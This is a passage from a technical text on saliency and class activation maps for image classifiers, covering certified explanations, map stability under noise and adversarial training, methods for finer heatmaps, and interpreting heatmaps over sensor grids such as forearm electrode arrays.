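Averaging usually makes maps steadier but gives no guarantee for any particular pixel. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, derive one, which works with any saliency method:

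1. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$.
2. Compute a map for each copy and mark the top $K$ percent of its pixels as important.
3. For each pixel, test whether it would be important in more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all possible noisy copies, or unimportant in more than that share.
4. Certify the pixel as important or unimportant if the test succeeds with 99.9 percent confidence. Otherwise, abstain.

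A certified pixel keeps its label under any image change shorter than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With these settings, $R$ is 0.10.

This radius is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows one colour value to change by a tenth of its range, or every value to change by less than a tenth of a grey level. The random changes of 8 grey levels in the early experiments were about 120 times this radius. The guarantee applies only to the averaged, two-valued map, so the map from the original image may still change. It also doesn't establish that the network used the certified pixels.

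Each certified map requires 100 ordinary ones. That is practical for gradients, but RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the scores, used 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one photo would take 600,000 runs of the network. Anani and colleagues limited their tests to 100 photos because of the computation required. A larger radius requires either more noise, which degrades the classifier, or a stricter $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.95$, they could certify almost nothing with 100 copies. Even a pixel that was important in all 100 would not have passed, because a pixel with a true share of 95 percent has a 0.6 percent chance of that result, and the test's maximum error rate was 0.1 percent.

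Among input-pixel maps, those from RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the score backward through the network) had the most certified pixels, while those from pixel gradients and integrated gradients had almost none.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead certify the stability of the prediction. They keep only the parts of the image that an explanation selects, add a few more parts at random and record how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the selected parts of a photo, but predicted a coral reef when given three more parts.

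Estimating the survival rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes 738 runs, regardless of image size. Earlier certificates of this kind applied only to a heavily smoothed classifier, which was less accurate, but the method of Jin and colleagues works on the original classifier. Their certificate doesn't show whether a slight change to the image would change the map.

### Are class activation maps steadier?

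Class activation maps should be steadier under noise than pixel gradients. In a standard ResNet, the channel weights for a class are the same for every image, so noise can change the map only by changing the feature maps. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, noise can also change the weights, but averaging over 49 cells would reduce independent errors by a factor of seven. Adding up hundreds of channels should cancel some of the remaining noise.

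The certification experiments partly confirm this. On ResNet-18, class activation methods at the final layer had far more certified pixels than most gradient methods had at the input. But every method was steadier at the final layer than at the input, even one that covers parts of the feature map one at a time and uses no gradients. Grad-CAM and its relatives performed poorly when Anani and colleagues applied them at the input layer, although they still averaged gradients there. The coarse grid and the features of the last layer therefore seem to matter more than the averaging. On a vision transformer, class activation maps had few certified pixels even at the final layer.

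Averaging doesn't protect a map from every kind of noise. *CF-CAM* (2025) added noise to a network's gradients instead of to the pixels. Of four class activation methods, Grad-CAM was the least robust, and on lung images its marked regions shifted and spread out. This tests how the methods' calculations handle corrupted gradients, but pixel noise can't corrupt the gradients at the last layer of a standard ResNet.

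Gradients can also become too small to be useful. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) points out that Grad-CAM's weights shrink towards zero when an output is close to its maximum. Rescaling the map then stretches whatever remains to full brightness. Using the raw class score instead of the softmax probability avoids the problem at the output, but it can still arise in earlier layers.

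### Training the network to have steadier gradients

If curvature causes the instability, one could train a flatter network instead of repairing its maps. Adversarial training comes close to doing this. At each step, it searches for a small change to the image that raises the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed image.

*SAM* (2020) compared gradient maps before and after adding a lot of random noise to the image. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for robust networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, so the noise had almost completely changed how their maps ranked the pixels.

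Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training improves one kind of stability but worsens another. They trained three versions of a network on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (photos of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). One version had ordinary training, another had adversarial training, and the third had adversarial training and a smoothing block after the first group of layers. The block blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original features.

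One study measured stability under pixel noise by using a structural similarity index to compare the maps of clean and noisy images that had the same predicted class. Adversarial training made the maps more similar on all three datasets, and smoothing increased the similarity further.

Their second measure, relative output stability, divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores $z$:

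$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert \big(M(x)-M(x')\big)/M(x) \big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same prediction, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Like maximum sensitivity, it is a worst case, and lower values are better. These are the results for pixel gradients, averaged over 1,000 test images per dataset, with the accuracy of each network on unaltered images:

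| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| ImageNette, accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |

Adversarial training made output stability worse on every dataset, and Gaussian smoothing reversed only part of this effect. Other filters sometimes did better. An averaging filter, for example, lowered the ImageNette value to 2.52, below that of ordinary training. Adversarial training also made the measure worse for integrated gradients on all three datasets. The paper reports two values for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network, 4.36 and 4.16, one above and one below the 4.25 for ordinary training.

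ROS could have increased without the maps changing more. Adversarial training makes a network's output scores change less when the image changes, which reduces the denominator. It also produces sparser maps, and dividing by their near-zero pixel scores can make small changes look huge. Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from changes in the maps.

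They also showed pixel-gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the network's classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58 percent found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. But the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on these two datasets, so clean, steady maps can evidently lead people to place more trust in less accurate networks.

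### Adding a constant to every image

In the experiments so far, a change in the map could reflect a change in the network's behaviour near the image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ruled this out. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the shift in its first layer. If the shift is $m$, the new bias is

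$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

From then on, the two networks compute exactly the same numbers for the same digit, and both are 98.3 percent accurate.

If a single pixel has a value of 0.5, a weight of 2 and no bias, the output is 1, and so is the gradient times the pixel value. Shifting the pixel to −0.5 and setting the bias to 2 keeps the output at 1, but the gradient times the pixel value becomes −1. For a black pixel, the same shift changes this product from 0 to −2, so the empty background seems important.

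Pixel gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline did not. Averaging over noisy copies didn't help, because the average behaves like the underlying method. Class activation maps should pass this test, since everything after the first layer is the same in both networks.

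Integrated gradients also passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. But the constant can also be a picture. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit image and adjusted the biases to cancel it, the cat appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline.

One reply is that the baseline has to move with the data. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so a zero baseline makes the two integrated gradients maps compare the digit with different images. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the property that the result stays the same if one shifts the input and baseline together and adjusts the model, just as a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius should give the same explanation for the same temperatures. This also works for the cat if the user adds it to the baseline too. The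 differing maps don't violate the requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues set for their method, because it demands equal maps only from networks that give equal outputs for every input, and these two networks respond differently to the same array of numbers.

The objection still matters in practice, because users often don't know which pixel values mean "nothing here".

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that some of these failures may be unavoidable. A linear model has weights and a bias, and one score per pixel can't represent both. They prove that no saliency map can both fully account for the output and depend on the input only through the local linear model. They therefore give the biases their own scores. In the one-pixel example, the pixel and bias scores are then 1 and 0 before the shift, and −1 and 2 after it.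 Both pairs sum to the output of 1, but the pixel's score still changes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the practical version of the method leaves out the biases of the fully connected layer, so its scores no longer sum exactly to the output.

A more drastic option is to remove the network's biases, because it can't cancel a shift in this way without them. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) removed them from AlexNet, VGG16 and a ResNet-50, and found that accuracy on ImageNet fell only marginally.

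### When an unstable map is correct

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute their results to the fragility of the network rather than to the saliency methods. A pixel-gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the score is at one particular image, and it does so correctly before and after the change. The training experiments support their view, since the same gradient method gives steadier maps on networks that are more robust to noise.

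Whether such a map is useful depends on what the user wants to know. In the ripple example, the gradient correctly identifies which pixel would change the score most if adjusted very slightly. But it will sometimes give the wrong answer about which pixel contributed more to the score, even though the network's reliance on the two pixels has hardly changed.

Instability isn't evidence of faithfulness either. In *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, Sengupta and Anastasio (2026) designed a map to show how predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the image. On chest X-rays and retinal scans, their maps of clean and adversarially altered images were almost uncorrelated, and less correlated than the attribution maps they tested for comparison. A sensitivity map is expected to react strongly to such changes, but Sengupta and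 Anastasio warn that this doesn't prove the map faithful. They also didn't require the prediction to stay the same, so some maps may have changed because the predicted diagnosis did.

Covering the old and new marked regions in both versions of the image can show whether the network's reliance on them has changed or only the map has. If covering the old region lowers the score as much as before and covering the new one still has little effect, probably only the map has changed. If the two effects have swapped, the map reflects a real change in which region the network relies on.

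## Methods that produce finer maps, and whether the detail is real

A 7 by 7 class activation map has 49 scores, one for each block of the image, so a finer heatmap needs more information about where the important pixels lie within each block. Some methods get this information from the classifier, by reading its earlier layers or running it on altered copies of the image. Others get it from the image's edges and colours, which may not have affected the prediction.

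### Earlier layers

VGG-16's final feature maps are 7 by 7 cells, but the maps after earlier pooling steps are 14 by 14, 28 by 28 and 56 by 56. Features in these earlier maps are less closely tied to a class. For example, a channel that responds to curved edges is active on both a dog's ear and a car's wheel. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it would highlight both.

LayerCAM (2021) gives each cell its own weight, which is the gradient at that cell, or zero if the gradient is negative:

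$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

This is HiResCAM without the negative gradients. Gradients get noisier further from the output, and so do the maps. FG-CAM, which Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, proposed two years later, avoids gradients in the early layers:

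1. Compute channel weights at the last convolutional layer, for example with Grad-CAM, and multiply each feature map by its weight.
2. Divide each resulting value among the cells of the previous layer that produced it, in proportion to their positive contributions.
3. Repeat until the grid is fine enough, then add up the channels and set negative values to zero.

If a value of 6 came from contributions of 2, 4 and −3, the three earlier cells get 2, 4 and 0.

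Qiu and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photos by keeping the highest-scoring half of the pixels and blurring the rest. They used two measures that the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists among the most common for class activation maps:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{average increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

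Here $Y_i$ is the probability of the class for the original photo and $O_i$ the probability for the partly blurred one. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one photo and rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on another, the average drop is 12.5 percent and the average increase is 50 percent. A good map should have a low drop and a high increase.

| Average drop (%) | 14 × 14 cells | 28 × 28 cells | 56 × 56 cells |
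|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |

FG-CAM held up best on finer grids, but 16 times as many cells didn't improve its score. A test that keeps half of the picture may not be sensitive to such fine detail. The comparison also leaves out Grad-CAM at the last layer, where people normally use it, so it doesn't show that the fine maps are more faithful than an ordinary coarse one. FG-CAM inherits any errors in the channel weights it starts from. If Grad-CAM marks a second dog that the classifier ignored, FG-CAM will trace that dog in detail.

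### Shifted copies of the image

Running the classifier on a shifted image can reveal detail finer than one cell. In the earlier example of two birds in one 32-pixel block, the cell scored 4 whether each bird contributed 2 or one bird contributed all 4. If the birds are at pixels 8 and 24, shifting the image 16 pixels to the right moves the second bird into the next block. The two cells now score 2 and 2 if the birds contribute equally, 4 and 0 if only the left one contributes, and 0 and 4 if only the right one does.

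Averaging the two maps would lose some of this information. If only the left bird matters, the original map marks pixels 0 to 31 and the shifted map, once realigned, marks pixels −16 to 15. Their average is highest from 0 to 15, the correct half of the original block, but the marked area is 48 pixels wide. Locating the bird properly requires treating the scores as equations. The block from 0 to 31 contributes 4 in total and the block from 16 to 47 contributes nothing, so all of the importance must lie between 0 and 15.

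A shift by a whole number of strides adds no information, because it only moves the same scores to other cells. Wide receptive fields also reduce the benefit of shifting. If a cell's response falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, about what Kim and colleagues measured for VGG-16, the scores for the left bird alone are 3.9 and 3.0 instead of 4 and 0. Small errors in the scores can then change the solution a lot.

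Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, solve such equations for 100 copies of an image, all but one of them rotated and shifted. If $g_l$ is the Grad-CAM map of copy $l$, $A_l$ the known rotation and shift, and $D$ the reduction to the coarse grid, they look for the fine map $h$ that minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{l}\lVert D A_l h - g_l\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

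Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours flat patches with sharp borders, so the penalty may create some of the borders in the result. Morbidelli and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by hand to give good maps on five images.

They tested the method on VGG-16 by drawing boxes around the marked regions. With one guess per image, a single Grad-CAM map gave an error of 59.1 percent. Simply averaging the 100 maps raised the error to 59.6 percent, while the full method lowered it to 57.3 percent. Jitter-CAM also combines maps from many altered copies of the input.

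The equations assume that all the copies share one true importance map. But a classifier might rely on a dog's muzzle in the upright photo and on its ear in a rotated one. The solution would then be a compromise that doesn't accurately describe the importance map of either photo.

### Enlarged copies

*CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, enlarges the image instead, in about seven steps from 224 to roughly 1,000 pixels. For each size at which the predicted class stays the same, it takes the last layer's feature maps and gradients and resizes them to 224 pixels. It averages the feature maps and the gradients separately over these sizes, multiplies the two averages pixel by pixel and adds up the channels. At 1,000 pixels, the last layer of a ResNet has about 32 by 32 cells, each covering only 7 by 7 pixels of the original image.

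Jalwana and colleagues attribute the strength of CAMERAS partly to the detail in the gradients. That detail can't contribute on a ResNet, because the gradients at the last layer are the same in every cell. On a ResNet, CAMERAS amounts to averaging the class activation maps of the enlarged copies of the image.

They tested the method with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest point falls on the object. With a ResNet-50 on COCO, a set of everyday photos, its accuracy was 69.9 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for Grad-CAM. With VGG-16 on the Pascal VOC dataset, it scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM, at 86.2 percent compared with 86.6 percent.

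The extra samples are real, but the network computes them from objects enlarged to as much as four times their usual size. *NAF* (2025), which compares ways of enlarging the feature maps of general-purpose vision models, found that doubling the input size improved segmentation scores by 4.65 points on average, while quadrupling it lowered them by 6.25. Models can evidently perform worse at unfamiliar scales, and even when the class label stays the same, the classifier may be using different evidence.

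### Edges from pixel gradients

Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced together with Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map of the same image. The Grad-CAM map changes only gradually within one block, so how the pixels there rank depends almost entirely on guided backpropagation, which produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog".

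The coarse map therefore limits the product to the right animal, but the whiskers it shows would have appeared for either class. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could match a map to its object, using the product raised the share of correct answers from 44 to 61 percent. But sharp whiskers on the cat are not evidence that the classifier used them.

### Upsamplers that follow the picture

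A trained upsampler learns to enlarge a coarse map, usually guided by the original image. *F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) attaches a decoder to a classifier and trains it on labels taken from the classifier's own coarse map. Each training step uses random pixels from the brightest parts of the map as examples of "object" and random pixels from the darkest parts as examples of "background". Two other terms in the training objective encourage the decoder to treat nearby pixels of similar colour alike and to make both regions large.

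Belharbi and colleagues wanted to locate objects, so they consider it a defect that class activation maps often cover only an object's most distinctive part. If a classifier recognises a bird by its head, their training encourages the decoder to mark the whole bird. This makes the map more useful for finding birds but less accurate as an explanation of how the classifier recognises them.

*FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the feature maps before the heatmap is computed. Like the equations for shifted copies, its training finds fine feature maps that reproduce the network's coarse output for slightly shifted, zoomed and flipped versions of an image. One version fits a small network to each image that computes a pixel's features from its position and colour. Another learns a filter that works on any image and computes each pixel's features as a weighted average of nearby cells, with more weight on those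 that are closer and more similar in colour.

The version fitted to each image can recover real detail from altered copies of that image, but it also takes the image's colours as input. *FeatUp* reports that including the colours dramatically improves the fine detail, so some of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

Later upsamplers mostly kept the weighted average and changed how they compute the weights. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) compares the colour and texture around each pixel with a mix of image and network features at each cell. *AnyUp* (2025) and NAF work with networks they were not trained on. Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) found that earlier upsamplers let texture leak across boundaries where an object and its background look similar. They guide their own upsampler, *PixelUp*, with a second, pretrained vision network.

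With any of these weighted averages, sharper feature maps don't add information about the class score within a cell. If $a_{pq}$ is the weight of cell $q$ at pixel $p$, the class activation map computed from the enlarged features is

$$\hat M_c(p) = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_q a_{pq} A^k_q = \sum_q a_{pq}\,M_c(q)$$

which is just the coarse map blended with the same weights. In PixelUp, those weights don't depend on the classifier at all. For the two birds in one block, such an upsampler would probably give both a crisp outline and the same brightness, even if only one of them had contributed to the score.

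### FeatUp's heatmap test

*FeatUp* also tested class activation maps directly, using a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, and enlarging its features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224. The test covered 2,000 ImageNet photos that the model had classified correctly. As in the FG-CAM experiment, the researchers kept the top half of each map and blurred the rest:

| Features used for the map | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) |
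|---|---|---|
| Original 14 × 14 grid | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Bilinear interpolation | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| Denser grid from overlapping patches | 11.48 | 4.97 |
| Larger input image | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| FeatUp, general filter | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, fitted to each image | 8.84 | 5.60 |

FeatUp did best on both measures, but the differences are small. The difference between an increase of 5.60 percent and one of 4.91 percent is about 14 photos out of 2,000.

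Overlapping patches and larger inputs take their extra samples from the network, yet both had a larger average drop than simple interpolation. The network may work less well on these unfamiliar inputs. Alternatively, maps that follow object outlines may score better on this test because they leave a complete, natural-looking object for the classifier to recognise. Running the same test on outlines drawn without access to the classifier could distinguish these explanations. If those outlines scored as well as FeatUp, the test would not be evidence that the detail comes from the classifier.

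The classifier in this test also used max pooling, so each channel affected the score only through its most active cell. A class activation map attributes part of the score to every cell where the channel is active, so even the coarse map was not an exact breakdown of the score.

Research on the later upsamplers has mostly measured other tasks. Couairon and colleagues report that JAFAR improves class activation maps, among other tasks. *LoftUp* (2025) used its features to track objects in video and improved contour accuracy by 97.6 percent over the coarse features. NAF raised segmentation scores by 7.46 points on average, compared with 4.13 for bilinear interpolation. PixelUp beat NAF in 20 of 21 segmentation comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points on street scenes and 0.5 on two other datasets. These results show that the upsamplers find object boundaries well, but they do not show that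 a classifier used those boundaries.

### Why finding the object is not enough

A faithful map can miss the object, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises boats by the water. Jalwana and colleagues show a real case, a photo that an Inception network labels "chocolate sauce" because of the spoon. Earlier researchers had found this mistake by altering parts of the image. A map that marks the spoon would count as a miss in a localisation test.

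Qiu and colleagues' results also show localisation improving while faithfulness worsens. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with CLRP, a variant designed to separate the classes better. CLRP put 59.5 percent of its map inside the object's box, compared with 48.4 percent for LRP, but its average drop, the measure of faithfulness, was worse, at 30.6 percent compared with 25.5 percent.

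Denoising FG-CAM's maps had a similar effect. On the 56 by 56 grid, the share inside the box rose from 50.9 to 65.5 percent. Qiu and colleagues also measured faithfulness by adding pixels to a blurred image in order of importance, removing them from the original in the same order, and subtracting the average confidence during removal from the average during addition. This score fell slightly, from 0.494 to 0.486, even though localisation was much better.

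### Networks that keep hidden layers readable

Changing the network can also make maps of its hidden layers cleaner. When a convolution moves two positions at a time, different input positions are multiplied by different filter weights. With a 2 by 2 filter of three 1s and a −1, the gradient is 1 at three of every four positions and −1 at the fourth, even on a blank image. This produces a checkerboard in gradient-based maps of hidden layers.

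Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) replaced all but the first of these layers with a bilinear surrogate, made up of an ordinary convolution, a bilinear reduction and another convolution. Like the anti-aliased networks, the surrogate smooths before discarding samples. The team trained each surrogate to imitate the layer it replaced and left the rest of the network unchanged. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 percent. On microscope images of tissue, early-layer maps showed individual cell nuclei, while last-layer maps marked only the tumour as a whole.

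The smoother maps had mixed faithfulness scores on ImageNet. Averaged over networks and hidden layers, the score for adding important pixels rose by 2.1 percent, but the score for removing them was 11.8 percent worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some pixels more than their neighbours because of how it skips positions. If so, part of the checkerboard correctly described the original network, and the smooth map describes only the surrogate.

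Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a network, FA-CNN, whose channels each belong to one class. The score for a class is the average of all values in its channels, so averaging those channels gives the Grad-CAM map for that class. A single run yields the maps for all classes. To keep the channels' meaning similar from layer to layer, each layer changes its input only a little:

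$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac1L\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac1L\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big)$$

Here $X_L$ is the output of layer $L$ and $F$ is the layer's usual computation. In the 24th layer, for example, the new part has a weight of 1/24. The network was 81.8 percent accurate on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 83.4 percent for a ResNet-18 with standard training.

This design makes the channels easier to interpret but doesn't give the last layer a finer grid. Maps from earlier layers were noisier, and layer 18 did worse than layer 24 when Farvardin and Chapman removed pixels and measured accuracy. At the last layer, methods that cover parts of the image did better when up to 20 percent of the pixels were removed, and about equally well when 40 to 60 percent were removed.

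### The methods compared

| Method | Source of the extra detail | Cost | Evidence for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | Earlier layers | One backward pass | Average drop worsens as the grid gets finer |
| FG-CAM | Earlier layers, starting from last-layer scores | One backward pass, plus passing scores back | Low average drop, but no comparison with last-layer Grad-CAM |
| Augmented Grad-CAM | Rotated and shifted copies, plus a preference for sharp borders | 100 maps and an optimisation per image | Localisation only |
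| CAMERAS | Enlarged copies | About seven runs, most on larger images | Mainly localisation |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel gradients | Two backward passes | People name the object more often, but the fine detail hardly depends on the class |
| F-CAM | Colours and assumptions about object size | Training a decoder | Localisation only |
| FeatUp, fitted to each image | Altered copies and image colours | An optimisation per image | Slightly better average drop and increase |
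| FeatUp's filter and later upsamplers | The image, or a second network | Training an upsampler, then one quick pass | Small gains for FeatUp; mostly segmentation, depth and tracking for the others |
| Bilinear surrogate | Hidden layers | Training replacement layers | Better when adding pixels, worse when removing them |
| FA-CNN | None at the last layer | Training a new network | Last-layer map equals Grad-CAM; weaker than covering methods when few pixels are removed |

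## Reading heatmaps when the input is a grid of sensors

Image networks also process data that doesn't come from cameras, such as voltages from electrodes on the skin, air pressures around a wing or sea temperatures from a climate record. A sensor grid is an array of physical sensors, or a grid of measured or simulated values, whose readings go into a model as an image. Upsamplers that sharpen a heatmap along the edges in a picture are of little use here, because a grid of 64 voltages has hardly any edges. People also expect the heatmap to be more precise. In a photo of a dog, the red patch only has to be roughly on the dog, but an engineer might use an electrode marked in red to decide which muscle a prosthetic hand should monitor.

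### What a position stands for

Arrays of physical sensors often have very few inputs. An 8 by 8 electrode grid has 64, while a 224 by 224 photo has 50,176 pixels. Each position in the grid also corresponds to a fixed physical location. A dog can be anywhere in a photo, but row 3, column 5 of an electrode grid on the forearm records from the same spot every time, as long as the patch doesn't move. Researchers can therefore average heatmaps over many recordings and still know what each position refers to.

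Neighbouring sensors usually give similar readings because whatever they measure spreads over several of them. The same is true of neighbouring pixels in a photo, but hardly anyone needs to know which of two adjacent pixels the model used.

Positions that are far apart in the array can be close together in reality. Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, trained networks on simulated weather maps of 768 by 1,152 points. The first and last columns are neighbours on the globe, so the networks pad each side with values from the other. Ordinary heatmap software doesn't do this when it enlarges a map. The points also get closer together towards the poles, so a block of 32 by 32 points is about 1,100 kilometres wide at the equator but half as wide at 60 degrees north.

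In some datasets, the order of the channels is arbitrary. If an 8 by 8 image lists 64 sensors in the order they were plugged in, four adjacent pixels may belong to sensors in four different parts of the real layout. Scores for individual sensors can still be plotted on that layout, but a coarse map can't, because each of its cells mixes unrelated sensors.

A position can also hold several quantities, such as wind, moisture and pressure. Grad-CAM adds up all channels of a layer, so it can mark a storm but can't show which of these quantities the network relied on. Radke and colleagues instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores each quantity at each point. Moisture mattered most, and surface pressure hardly mattered. But the method always gives an input of zero a score of zero. After standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, zero is the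 average reading. An average wind speed therefore scores zero, even if the network relied on it to rule out a storm.

### Four cells over 64 electrodes

Suppose an 8 by 8 electrode grid with 10 mm between neighbours feeds a small network. The network applies a padded 3 by 3 convolution and 2 by 2 pooling, then repeats both steps. The convolutions keep the grid the same size and each pooling step halves its sides, so the final map is 2 by 2. Each of its four cells lies over 16 electrodes, an area of 40 by 40 mm.

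The receptive fields are much larger. By the earlier formula, their width grows from 1 electrode to 3, 4, 8 and finally 10. The top left cell's field starts three positions outside the grid, in the padding, so it covers the first seven rows and columns, or 49 of the 64 electrodes. The other three cells' fields also cover 49 electrodes each. The 36 electrodes in the middle can influence all four cells, and only the four corner electrodes can influence just one.

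Enlarging the map to 8 by 8 gives every electrode a value, but the resulting heatmap can't single out one electrode. If the top left cell scores 1 and the others 0, bilinear interpolation fills the top row with 1, 1, 0.88, 0.63, 0.38, 0.13, 0 and 0. The second row is identical, so the four electrodes in that corner tie for the maximum. The same happens in whichever corner has the strongest cell, so the heatmap can never peak only in the middle, even if the active muscle is there. A muscle under the centre might raise all four cells equally and produce a uniform map.

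### Sensors, resizing and the network's own grid

The sensors set the first limit on resolution. Two peaks in the same row need at least one electrode between them to be separate, just as two peaks in a heatmap need a cell between them. With electrodes 10 mm apart, the peaks must therefore be at least 20 mm apart. Skin and fat also blur the signals before they are recorded, and no saliency method can recover a distinction that the electrodes didn't record.

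Software often interpolates the readings before the model receives them, for example to fit a network that expects 224 by 224 pixels. Each electrode then corresponds to a block of 28 by 28 pixels, and a pixel-gradient map has 50,176 values, although there are still only 64 measurements. One can undo this. If pixel $p$ is a weighted sum of the readings $r_s$ with interpolation weights $a_{ps}$, the chain rule gives

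$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_s} = \sum_p a_{ps}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}$$

Converting the pixel gradients back into one gradient per electrode removes the fine pattern between electrodes. Removing it is correct, because no real recording could have varied independently there.

The network's own grid can be even coarser, as in the example with four cells. Whether denser sensors help depends on how the data reaches the network. If someone replaces the electrodes with a 16 by 16 grid at 5 mm spacing and feeds its readings directly to the small network, the final map has 4 by 4 cells of 20 by 20 mm. But if software resizes the data from both grids to 224 by 224 pixels for a ResNet-50, each cell of the final map covers about 11 mm for both grids.

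### Muscle recordings: comparing whole grids

A coarse map can still be suitable for a coarse question. *Leveraging Agonistic-Antagonistic Coactivation in Single-Grid HDsEMG for Hand Gesture Recognition* (Darwish, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 20 people who wore two 8 by 8 electrode grids with 10 mm spacing. One grid covered the flexors, the forearm muscles that bend the fingers and wrist, and the other covered the extensors, which straighten them. A network classified 16 hand movements from 200 milliseconds of signal. It processed each grid in a separate branch that ended in 3 by 3 feature maps, then combined the branches.

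Darwish and colleagues wanted to know which grid mattered more, so they averaged the Grad-CAM map over each whole grid, keeping negative values. The extensor average was higher for 10 of the 16 movements. This is weak evidence of a preference, since 16 tosses of a fair coin give at least 10 heads about 23 percent of the time. They got a clearer result by training networks on one grid alone:

| Input | Balanced accuracy, one network for all 20 people (%) | Balanced accuracy, a network per person, averaged (%) |
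|---|---|---|
| Both grids | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Extensors only | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| Flexors only | 84.4 | 87.6 |

They attribute the flexors' weaker results partly to anatomy. The flexors lie in about three layers, and little of the signal from the deeper ones reaches the skin. Even so, the flexor grid did better than the extensor grid for four people, by 2 to 7 percentage points.

The single-grid networks show how much information each grid contains, but not how much the combined network used each grid. If the two grids contain largely the same information, the combined network could rely mainly on either.

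Enlarging these 3 by 3 maps to cover the whole grid would show important electrodes in the wrong places. The branches use no padding, so each cell draws on a 6 by 6 block of electrodes, and the centres of neighbouring blocks are only 10 mm apart. Stretching the map would put the outer cells about 17 mm too far from the grid's centre.

### Silica glass: from 32 by 32 cells to 4 by 4

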